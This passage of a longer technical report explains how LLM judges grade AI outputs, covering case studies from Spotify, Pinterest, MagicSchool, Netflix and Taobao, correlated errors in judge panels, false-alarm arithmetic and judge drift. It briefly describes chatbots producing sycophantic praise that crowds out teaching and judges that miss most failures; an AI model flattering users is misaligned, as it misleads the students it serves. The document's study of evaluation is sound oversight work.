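Singh and colleagues compared average scores, so their study can't show how often a judge and a person agreed on the same conversation. Agreement on single items can differ widely from agreement on averages. Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, measured both at Spotify, using a public collection in which 51 people said how much they wanted to watch certain movies.

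GPT-5 was a weak guide to whether a person would want a particular movie. It received the person's past ratings and predicted their interest in other movies on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers then paired movies the person had some interest in with movies they had none in. GPT-5 put 56 percent of these pairs in the right order, tied 26 percent and reversed 18 percent.

It did much better at ranking 14 recommender systems. Penha and colleagues measured the match between its ranking and the human one with Kendall's tau:

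τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.87, slightly below 0.90, a common threshold for acceptable agreement between two independent sets of human labels. If there are no ties, a value of 0.87 means the two rankings agree on about 93 percent of pairs of systems.

Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose 60 percent of system A's recommendations are good and 50 percent of system B's are. A judge passes 70 percent of good recommendations and 30 percent of bad ones, so it is wrong 30 percent of the time. It passes 54 percent of A's recommendations (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 50 percent of B's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but A still scores higher. Chance could easily reverse the order with 100 recommendations from each system, but would be very unlikely to with 5,000. The Spotify results show the same pattern. Tau was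 0.56 with 10 predictions per person and 0.87 with 100, and doubling that to 200 brought no improvement.

More data will not help if the judge errs at different rates on the two systems. Suppose B writes polished descriptions, and the judge passes 40 percent of its bad recommendations instead of 30. B's score rises to 55 percent, and B wins even though it is the worse system. The bias that Balog and colleagues found could have this effect whenever a company compares a ranker built on a language model with an older one.

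Penha and colleagues also tried scoring separate criteria, such as genre, mood and pacing, and adding up the scores. The finer scale broke most of the ties, so the share of pairs in the right order rose from 56 to 69 percent and the share in the wrong order rose from 18 to 27 percent. Among the pairs the judge didn't tie, the share in the right order fell from 76 to 72 percent. Splitting a verdict into criteria therefore doesn't always make it more accurate, at least when the criteria all count equally.

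Spotify used a judge of this kind to help choose podcast recommenders for human review and A/B tests. In one comparison of two models, the judge and 20 employees picked the same one, while a metric based on past listening scored the other higher. This test is too small to show how often the judge picks the better model, but the task suits a judge whose average scores are more reliable than its single verdicts.

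### When the judge and the label disagree

In the planted-error experiment, 209 of the judges' 1,348 flags were on answers that did not repeat the planted error. Counting those 209 as false alarms gives a precision of 85 percent. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 of them and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. Two more were mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear.

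One answer discussed how recent changes at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had affected lease reporting. It avoided the planted error but credited the SEC with an accounting rule that, according to the source, came from a different body. Grok flagged this mistake, which counted as a false alarm because the label recorded only whether the answer had repeated the planted error, even though the judges had been told to flag any factual error.

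The true precision was therefore higher than 85 percent, but we can't tell from the review how much higher, because one person did it on cases chosen to cover different kinds of behavior. Even if the sample had been random, finding no genuine false alarms among 25 cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12 percent. The researchers also checked some cases where the judges and labels agreed, which LinkedIn didn't do when it corrected its precedents. They checked 31 answers that were labeled clean and that the judges hadn't flagged, and all of them were clean.

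These judges had a source to check against, and their flags named a specific claim that a reviewer could verify. In at least 94 percent of the flags, they also cited a passage that the researchers had altered. Their results therefore don't show that judges in general are usually right when they disagree with a label. A reviewer has much less to check when a judge passes an output. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, an educational technology center at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models that judged one another's work on faulty student programs. The models recognized more than 96 percent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of wrong ones. A reviewer who looked only at the flags would miss most of the judges' mistakes.

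### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

One way to deal with an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, supports this if each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, adds that such panels will often look divided even when they work well. If five independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, at least one will dissent in about two-thirds of cases, but the majority will be right in 94 percent.

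The calculation changes if the judges share errors. Suppose every judge gets the same 10 percent of cases wrong, for instance because a false claim appears in the text they were all trained on. On the remaining cases, each judge is right 89 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right about 80 percent of the time overall.

| Five judges, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
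|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 89% |
| All five agree | 33% of cases | 60% of cases |
| All five are wrong when they agree | about 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 6 |

When judges share errors, the majority's accuracy can never exceed 90 percent, however many judges the company adds. Unanimity also loses most of its value. A unanimous verdict is wrong 17 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single judge, because the cases that fool every judge always produce a unanimous verdict. In this example, a divided panel is more reliable, and its majority is right about 97 percent of the time.

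Judges on real panels share many errors. Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger, more accurate models, which a company would most want on its panel, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

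In Mueller's study of peer review, a panel of eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Letting the models discuss a paper did not help, because they tended to shift in the same direction and kept their shared errors. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied panel and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both made the judges more independent and improved the panel's scores.

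The jury theorem also fails when judges are right less than half the time, as they were on the wrong outputs in AICET's study. If three independent judges each catch 25 percent of failures, a majority vote catches only 16 percent. Flagging an output whenever any judge objects would catch 58 percent. But if each judge wrongly flags 4 percent of acceptable outputs, the panel would flag nearly 12 percent of them. AICET found that majority voting helped only marginally.

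Amazon's researchers suggest counting the votes differently. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. The method in Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimates from the votes alone, without human labels, how judges vote together. In its most flexible version, it combines them like this:

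log-odds of "yes" = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second sum adjusts the result for each pair of judges that both vote yes. If two judges tend to make the same mistake, their joint vote can count for less than two separate votes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ways to combine the verdicts of six judges, including two Claude models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1. A simple majority was right 80 percent of the time on whether a passage answered a question, 69 percent on whether a comment was toxic, and 60 percent on whether a summary was accurate. Weighting the judges by their estimated reliability added only 1 to 3 percentage points. Accounting for shared errors raised the figures to 90, 79 and 68 percent. The toxicity test deliberately included many comments that human annotators had disagreed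 about, so some of the remaining toxicity "errors" may be defensible verdicts.

These are large gains for a method that needs no labels, but it can't fix every shared error. In the example of five judges, a case that fools all five gets the same votes as an easy one, so no weighting could separate the two. This is also a problem for Google's advice to run at least two models and use their consensus to spot declining quality without immediate human review, because a fault that all the models miss would leave the consensus intact. Disagreement between models is still an easy way to choose cases for experts to read, as long as the experts also read some of the unanimous ones.

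## What do a judge's errors do at production volume?

A small error rate produces a large number of errors when a judge grades a million outputs. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day and one in every thousand breaks the company's policy. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, far better than the 58 and 12 percent that Target measured for its own judge.

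| | Failures | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Judge passes | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 replies the judge flags, 900 are real failures. That is a precision of about 8 percent, so a reviewer has to read about 12 flags to find one failure. Precision is this low because failures are rare. If one reply in ten broke the policy, the same judge's precision would be 91 percent.

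Agreement rates hide this too, since the judge agrees with the experts on 99.0 percent of replies and a judge that passed everything would agree on 99.9 percent. Kappa has the opposite problem, coming to only 0.15 although the judge catches nine failures out of ten. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that kappa can fall toward zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. They recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of failures the judge flags and the share of acceptable outputs it passes. It is 94.5 percent here, and it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

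Even if the judge caught every failure, its precision would rise only to 9 percent. To reach 50 percent precision at its present sensitivity, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09 percent, or about one wrong flag per 1,100 acceptable replies.

How much a precision of 8 percent matters depends on how the company uses the flags. If it blocked every flagged reply, it would withhold 11 good replies for each bad one. But the flags are very useful for finding failures. The team of twenty reviewers described earlier, reading 9,600 replies a day, would find about 10 failures a day in a random sample, and about 790 if they read only flagged replies.

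### Correcting the failure rate

The judge flags 1.089 percent of replies, almost 11 times the true failure rate. A company that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this, because the flags consist of the failures it catches and its false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

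The correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

The corrected figure is fragile when failures are rare, because it depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the company believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9 percent when it is really 1 percent, its failure-rate estimate doubles to 0.21 percent. If it believes 1.1 percent, the estimate is negative. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less, with an assumed 80 percent instead of 90 giving 0.11 percent.

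A tenth of a percentage point is hard to pin down. To measure the false-alarm rate, people have to label replies and count how many of the acceptable ones the judge flagged. With 1,000 acceptable replies, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and with 10,000 it is still 0.1. Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from this approximate variance:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

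Here p is the flag rate, θ the failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. The judge grades n outputs, and people label m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ failures to measure the judge's error rates. With a million graded outputs, 10,000 labeled acceptable outputs and 100 labeled failures, the middle term is about 90 times the first and 1,000 times the last. The 95 percent interval runs from zero to roughly 0.3 percent. Grading ten million outputs instead of one million would barely narrow it.

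Pinterest has dealt with this problem in daily production for over a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. They calculate that when the true share is 0.1 percent, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, and plans its human checks around acceptable content, the source of most of the uncertainty.

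Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the ratio is 92 percent. Dobi and colleagues warn against measuring error rates on whatever labeled cases are available. If the judge errs more on risky or widely seen content, those cases will give the wrong correction, so Pinterest has people check cases from the same random sample it uses for the estimate.

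OpenAI has the same difficulty with conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company says these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

### Detecting a change

A judge that cannot measure the level of failures accurately may still detect an increase. Suppose failures double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day. The judge now flags 1,800 failures and 9,980 acceptable replies, so the flag rate rises from 1.089 to 1.178 percent. Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, give the general rule:

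change in flag rate = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × change in failure rate

The false alarms almost entirely cancel when the company compares the two days. If it estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the multiplier changes only from 0.89 to 0.891. The company can therefore tell that about 1,000 more replies a day are failing. It can't tell whether failures rose from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 2,100 to 3,100, because the starting number depends on the exact false-alarm rate.

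When the judge grades a million replies on each day, the standard error of the difference between the two flag rates is 0.015 percentage points. The increase of 0.089 points is about six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 10,000 replies a day, the same increase is only 0.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. If people graded 10,000 replies a day without mistakes, the increase they measured would be 1.8 standard errors. The judge's advantage comes entirely from volume, since it would have to grade more than 90,000 replies a day to match that.

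False alarms also add noise. Suppose a second judge misses half of all failures but has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent. Its flags rise from 1,499 to 1,998 when failures double, a difference of 8.4 standard errors. It detects the change more reliably than the first judge, and a third of its flags mark real failures even before the increase.

This is an exception to Collot and colleagues' advice to choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is always the one with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The gap is 0.89 for the first judge and 0.50 for the second. In their simulations, this criterion picked the best judge for ranking models 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for plain accuracy. But the simulated failure rates ranged from 1 to 50 percent. The gap measures how much of a change in the failure rate shows up in the flags, but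 it ignores noise, and noise matters more when failures are very rare.

All of these comparisons assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. If a new version of the chatbot fails no more often but writes in a style that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.09 percent, the judge will flag about 11,790 replies, almost exactly as many as if failures had doubled. As with the polished recommendations described earlier, a larger sample can't separate the two explanations.

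In an extreme case, changing error rates can reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that grades yes-or-no answers against its own. Suppose every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error, so the best system gets the lowest score.

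Labeling some of the flags is an easy way to check whether failures have really doubled. If they have, precision rises from 8 to 15 percent. If only the false-alarm rate has risen, precision falls slightly below 8 percent. With 500 flags from each version, the difference between 8 and 15 percent is more than three standard errors, and one person labeling a flag a minute would finish in about two days. The check would not reveal a new kind of failure that the judge misses.

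Dobi and colleagues report that, in many of Pinterest's policy areas, ambiguous cases and shifts in the mix of topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. The company compares weekly averages. When a sudden rise sets off an alert, it reruns the judge on the same items and sends the items that most influence the estimate to experts. It accepts the rise as real only after these checks.

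### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. Its AI judges grade replies after the fact and send the failures to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. Separate systems handle moderation in real time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to take up most of the analysts' attention.

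MagicSchool's pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97 to 11 percent in a single day. The vendor had upgraded the model that MagicSchool used as the judge. The chatbots' accuracy had not changed, but the staff had to investigate to be sure of that.

The everyday false alarms were a bigger problem. Over six months, the judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine each failure, and it confirmed only 6 percent. The other 94 percent weren't necessarily false alarms, because the second model also makes mistakes and may share some of the judges' errors. But a share this large is expected when real failures are much rarer than false alarms.

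MagicSchool made three changes to 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandled student distress or a reply that breaks off midway. First, it ran most of the judges up to five times on the same reply and raised an alert only if the reply failed every run. The runs stop as soon as the reply passes one, so most replies need only one run. Replies that fail at least once and then pass go into a lower-priority record.

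If the runs erred independently, requiring all three to flag an item would reduce a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to one in a million, and a sensitivity of 90 percent to 73 percent. In practice the errors mostly repeated. When MagicSchool ran three of its most important judges three times instead of once, with the rubrics unchanged, the number of flags fell by only about 40 percent on average. The same cut in the chatbot example would leave about 6,000 false alarms a day and raise precision to 13 percent at best.

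The second change was to choose a model for each judge separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgments about tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 worked best for checking mathematics and structure.

The third was to soften the rubrics, and Rohlfs and colleagues' records suggest that this helped the most. Depending on the judge, the new rubrics generally fail a reply only if the fault is unambiguous, affects most of the reply or is clear from the reply as a whole. For instance, the old sycophancy rubric could fail a reply for three phrases of praise close together, even if the reply also gave the student specific corrections. The new one fails a reply only if it contains at least five phrases of praise and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

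Softening a rubric changes what counts as a failure as well as how the judge grades. A reply with four compliments and little else could fail for excessive praise under the old rule but not under the new one. Some of the fall in false alarms therefore comes from the narrower definition of failure, which is an improvement only if the replies that now pass are acceptable.

To guard against going too far, MagicSchool wrote 570 replies with severe and obvious failures and checked that the judges still caught them. It rejected one draft rubric because the rubric passed a reply that answered a student's schoolwork question but ignored the student's remark that "everything is falling apart". The final judges caught all 570 failures.

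The main results come from a separate benchmark of 2,482 replies, which all 21 judges graded:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in all. After the changes, 0.08 percent of these were correct flags and 0.09 percent were false alarms, so precision was about one half. The 0.09 percent figure is very close to the false-alarm rate that the chatbot's judge would need for the same precision.

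The drop from 4,002 flags to 88 is too large to be an accident, but the exact precision is less certain. The company chose the new settings and reported the results on the same benchmark, with no held-out cases. All the benchmark cases were synthetic because real failures were too rare in production data to measure directly. The audits also differed, since people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier 4,002. If those rules wrongly dismissed some real failures, the original precision was higher than 0.6 percent, and part of the apparent rise from 24 real failures to 43 came from the change in auditing.

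Most of the confirmed failures were malformed or cut-off replies, the simplest kind. The judges for these raised 30 flags, all correct. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, of which only 13 were correct, a precision of 22 percent.

The perfect score on severe failures is weak evidence of how well judges catch moderate ones. MagicSchool dropped borderline cases from that set, along with any on which people and AI judges disagreed, and these were the cases judges were most likely to miss. Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring a unanimous verdict would be wrong for real-time moderation, where a missed failure reaches a student.

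Five other judges, meant to check whether a reply followed all the instructions in a conversation, never became precise enough to use. Their best versions still flagged 2 to 21 percent of the benchmark. The instructions are long and differ from one conversation to the next, so a fixed rubric can't cover them in advance. MagicSchool now thinks it more productive to write a separate judge for each of the most important instructions.

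### How many human labels are still necessary

People have to label some outputs to measure a judge's errors, and they could use the same time to measure the failure rate directly. Dorner and colleagues compared how many labels a company needs for an equally precise, unbiased estimate when it only labels a random sample and when it also has unlimited judge verdicts. The judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.

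When failures are rare, this share is about the judge's sensitivity times its precision. For the chatbot's judge, that is 0.90 × 0.08, or about 7 percent. If the company needed 100,000 labels without the judge, it would need about 93,000 with it.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed. For rare failures, this follows from comparing the two error counts. The system's errors are the failures the judge catches plus those it misses, while the judge's errors are its misses plus its false alarms. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the system, its false alarms must at least equal the failures it catches, so its precision can't exceed 50 percent. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100 percent, sensitivity times precision can't exceed 50 percent either. This limit applies to the chatbot's judge,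 which is right 99.0 percent of the time, because the chatbot is right 99.9 percent of the time.

In the experiments, using a judge usually saved less than half the labels. On a multiple-choice test, the savings exceeded half only when a leading model of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit does not apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, since the judge can then be more accurate than the system.

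A company can need more labels than a simple random sample would require if it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates and then corrects the flag rate for those errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the number of labels this method needs. Estimating the chatbot's failure rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 1.25 million labels with this method, compared with 100,000 for a simple random sample.

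Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only six of the 56 pairs needed fewer labels than direct checking, and none did on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it as a judge would take four times as many labels as checking directly. This is partly because GPT-5.5 answers about 80 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge can score high just by accepting most answers. These figures somewhat overstate the judges' usefulness because they leave out the work of finding failures to label. In the chatbot example, people would have to read about 100,000 random replies to find 100 failures.

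Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None of the seven judges they tested beat human labels alone on this data, although one did on an easier benchmark.

The correction method's one advantage is that the company can reuse its labels. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Direct checking, at 100,000 labels a day, would use up 1.25 million in less than two weeks. But a change like the one MagicSchool's vendor made would make the old labels useless overnight.

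The limit of one half assumes a random sample, so the company could save more labels by sampling flagged and passed replies separately. It could label about 4,000 of the chatbot's flagged replies and 13,000 of those that passed, then weight each group by its true size. In theory, these 17,000 labels give the same standard error as 100,000 labels on randomly chosen replies.

Pinterest uses the same principle to choose which content its judge labels. It samples items in proportion to their views and to a risk score from other models, then weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. At a fixed labeling budget, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But in simulations, favoring risky items too strongly made the estimate far less precise, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated it.

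The chatbot's owner would have a similar difficulty with the failures that the judge misses. Reviewers would expect to find only one or two failures among the 13,000 passed replies, and they would find none on about a quarter of days. Each failure they found would represent about 76 others, so the company would have a good estimate of the failures its judge catches but only a rough idea of how many it misses.

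## How is a judge kept accurate as products, policies and models change?

A judge's error rates hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. New content, a revised policy or a new judge model can change what the judge's scores mean, which is called drift. Drift from any of these causes can change a company's quality metrics even when the product stays the same.

### How drift imitates a change in the product

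Suppose a streaming service's descriptions of its titles are all acceptable, but the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of those for familiar titles and 25 percent of those for new releases, which its model knows less about. When new releases make up 10 percent of the sample, 93 percent of the descriptions pass. When a busy season raises their share to 35 percent, only 88 percent pass, although the descriptions are as good as before. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), about the recommender at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, calls this kind of problem "temporal misalignment". A static judge falls behind as shoppers change their habits, new kinds of product appear and the business updates its standards.

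A stricter policy also lowers the scores of outputs that haven't changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) gave a judge harsher instructions, such as reserving the top grade for flawless work. Its average scores for the same summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. When a company revises its policy, as LinkedIn did for job titles, the product may fall short of the new standard without having become worse, and a chart of scores from before and after the revision mixes the two standards.

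A new judge model can have an even larger effect, as MagicSchool found when its pass rate collapsed overnight. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared older and newer versions of judges on 977 Brazilian student essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance could explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, so a school that switched between two terms would have seen scores fall steeply even if the students' writing had not changed. Moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125 points. A more lenient judge is arguably more dangerous, because it can offset a real decline and leave the score stable, which few people would investigate.

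Updating a judge model can change more than its average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of several models graded the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to its scores could not reproduce Gemma 3's. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote specific reasons for each one, and the defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Someone who read a few of its explanations could easily have missed that the scores had become useless.

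### One version number for the whole judge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, describe a feature of Meta's Threads that lets people request more or less of a topic in their feeds. They argue that a validation result applies only to the exact combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks words) and threshold that was tested. In a blinded audit, people agreed with 94.4 percent of the judge's "Relevant" labels. In another experiment, the researchers used the same judge's numerical scores and counted posts scoring at least 0.8 as qualified. They did not claim 94.4 percent precision for that threshold, because the audit had covered only the labels.

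A judge's prompt and model need testing together because they interact. When Zhang and Yang reworded their prompt without changing its meaning, the older Mistral model graded much as before, while the newer one's scores regained some of the spread they had lost. A prompt that works with one model can therefore fail with its successor.

The right threshold also depends on the judge model. In Sunkavalli's study, with Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays failed even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Adjusting the judge's scores using 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed even though their human scores were too low. A company that changes its judge model and keeps the old threshold may block far more or far less than it intends.

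Even the software that reads the verdicts can affect the results. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and some pairs became much more accurate. But their program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. It did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

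A company can deal with all of this by giving the whole combination one version number, storing that number with every verdict, and retesting the judge whenever any part changes. This is harder when another company hosts the model. Sunkavalli warns that some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a different model. Asking for a fixed version helps only while the provider offers it, and one of the twelve judges in that study became unavailable before it was finished. A company that runs its own distilled judge, as LinkedIn does, avoids unannounced model changes.

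### Netflix's benchmark and rubrics

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how Netflix maintains a judge. The judge checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. These explanations typically compare the title with something the member has already watched, and Netflix generated hundreds of thousands of them a week during its experiments. The paper divides the judge's life into four phases: birth, training, deployment and monitoring.

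In the birth phase, Netflix's writing experts set the criteria and wrote guidelines for human raters. These guidelines also became the judge's first rubrics. The company then built a benchmark of about 900 labeled explanations. Experts wrote some with a known fault, a language model produced others close to the border between pass and fail, and the rest came from the system that writes the real explanations. Raters failed about 54 percent and gave a written reason each time. Failures are much rarer in real use, so a representative sample of 900 would have contained too few to learn from.

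Netflix tunes a separate judge for each of three confidential, essential criteria by improving the judge's rubric and leaving the model unchanged. The judge grades the benchmark examples, and another language model revises the rubric when the judge gives a wrong verdict or correctly rejects an example for the wrong reason. A second judge detects wrong reasons by comparing the first judge's reason with the human rater's.

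Netflix later passes the reasons to the system that writes the explanations, so a correct rejection for the wrong reason could lead that system to fix the wrong problem.

Netflix keeps the rubric with the highest score on examples set aside for validation:

score = 3 × (share of bad explanations rejected) + (share of good explanations passed) + (share of bad explanations rejected for the right reason)

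Suppose rubric A rejects 90 percent of bad explanations and passes 80 percent of good ones, while rubric B rejects 80 percent and passes 95 percent. Both reject 70 percent of bad explanations for the right reason. With a weight of three on rejecting bad explanations, rubric A scores higher, 4.20 to 4.05. With equal weights, rubric B would score higher, 2.45 to 2.40. The effective weight on catching bad explanations is more than three, because the term for right reasons also rewards only rejections of bad explanations.

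Netflix chose these weights because passing a bad explanation does more harm than rejecting a good one. The system rewrites a rejected explanation or, at worst, shows none, whereas members see a bad one that passes and may trust the recommendations less. Netflix also writes explanations for titles rather than for individual members, so one bad explanation can reach many people.

To find out whether the reasons helped, Kong and colleagues compared their method with one that learned only from wrong verdicts, repeating the comparison on eight different splits of the data. On one criterion, using reasons improved the detection of bad explanations more than the simpler method did, but made the judge reject more good ones. On another, the simpler method brought essentially no improvement, while using reasons improved detection and slightly raised the share of good explanations that passed. On the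 remaining criterion, the methods did equally well because the original rubric was already so good.

The second judge also needed checking, since its verdicts shape the rubric. Trained raters compared the reasons in 300 cases where both the first judge and a person had rejected an explanation, and the second judge agreed with the raters 98.6 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues point out that comparing reasons is much easier than judging an explanation. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the reasons differed. Both judges use models from the same family, so they may share some errors.

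### Three retries

In deployment, the judge checks every explanation before members see it. If an explanation fails any required criterion, the system adds the judge's reason to the writer's instructions and asks for another draft. After three failed retries, Netflix drops the explanation. More than 75 percent of explanations passed within this limit.

Netflix chose the retry limit after testing four writing models on 1,000 explanations. The three stronger models achieved at least 80 percent of their possible improvement within three or four retries. The weakest still passed less than half the time after twelve retries, so the judge's feedback could not make up for a weak writing model.

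Each retry also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge catches 90 percent of bad drafts and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of four consecutive bad drafts 34 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge tends to repeat its verdicts and the feedback should improve later drafts. But a judge's error rate on first drafts doesn't show how many bad explanations get through the whole process.

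### The weekly check

Netflix can look for this problem in its monitoring phase. Each week it draws about 300 explanations, with fixed shares for those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those it dropped. It favors newer titles, where drift is most likely. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict serves as the correct answer. Netflix scores the judge and each rater against that answer and requires

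judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters score 95, 92 and 89 percent, their average is 92 and their standard deviation is 3, so the judge must score at least 86, two standard deviations below the average. If they score 94, 84 and 74 on a harder sample, the judge needs only 64. This rule avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find difficult. However, it allows the judge to fall furthest below the average when raters disagree most, and they may disagree because new content has exposed a gap in the policy. A standard deviation based on three people is also very imprecise.

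If the judge falls below the limit on any metric, another round of tuning starts automatically on the expanded benchmark. A person must approve the new rubric before Netflix uses it, and the company keeps the old one in case it needs to revert. No retuning was triggered during the five-week A/B test, because the judge stayed within the limit every week, including on new titles. That is good evidence that the judge remained accurate for five weeks, but Netflix has tested the automatic response to drift only offline.

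The raters found problems that the agreement scores missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared superficial labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every requirement but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, which changes the standard for both the raters and the judge. Older labels may then be out of date, so Netflix would need to check them before using them to test the new rubric.

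### What the A/B test compared

The test covered tens of millions of members on Netflix's mobile app. Members who could see explanations watched 0.2 percent more content that was new to them than members who could not, and had 0.3 percent more sessions in which they found something to play. Both increases are relative and statistically significant, and Netflix considers changes of this size meaningful for a single feature.

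The control group saw no explanations, so the test measures the value of the whole feature. Explanations that no judge had checked might have produced the same gains, or smaller ones. To isolate the judge's contribution, Netflix would have needed another group that saw unchecked explanations from the same writing model. The company also received no complaints about the quality of the explanations, but this is weak evidence because few people would report a slightly misleading sentence about a film.

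### Less frequent checks at Taobao

At major version updates, Taobao's team has experts label recent outputs and compares their labels with the judge's. If the judge has become substantially worse, the team trains it further on the new labels. To keep the training data balanced, the team reuses older examples of rare grades and favors recent examples of common ones.

Training on human labels raised the accuracy of Taobao's judge from 57 to 90 percent on recommendation explanations and from 68 to 77 percent on descriptions of users' interests, according to the *RecGPT Technical Report*. These figures compare the judge before and after training, so they don't show how well the later checks detect drift. The report also doesn't give the number of checks that found a problem.

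Checking a judge at version updates takes much less work than Netflix's routine, which needs at least 900 individual ratings a week. It makes sense when most of the risk comes from the company's own releases. But shoppers' habits and the products on sale also change between releases, and a judge could be wrong for months before anyone compared its verdicts with an expert's.

### Disagreement as an alarm

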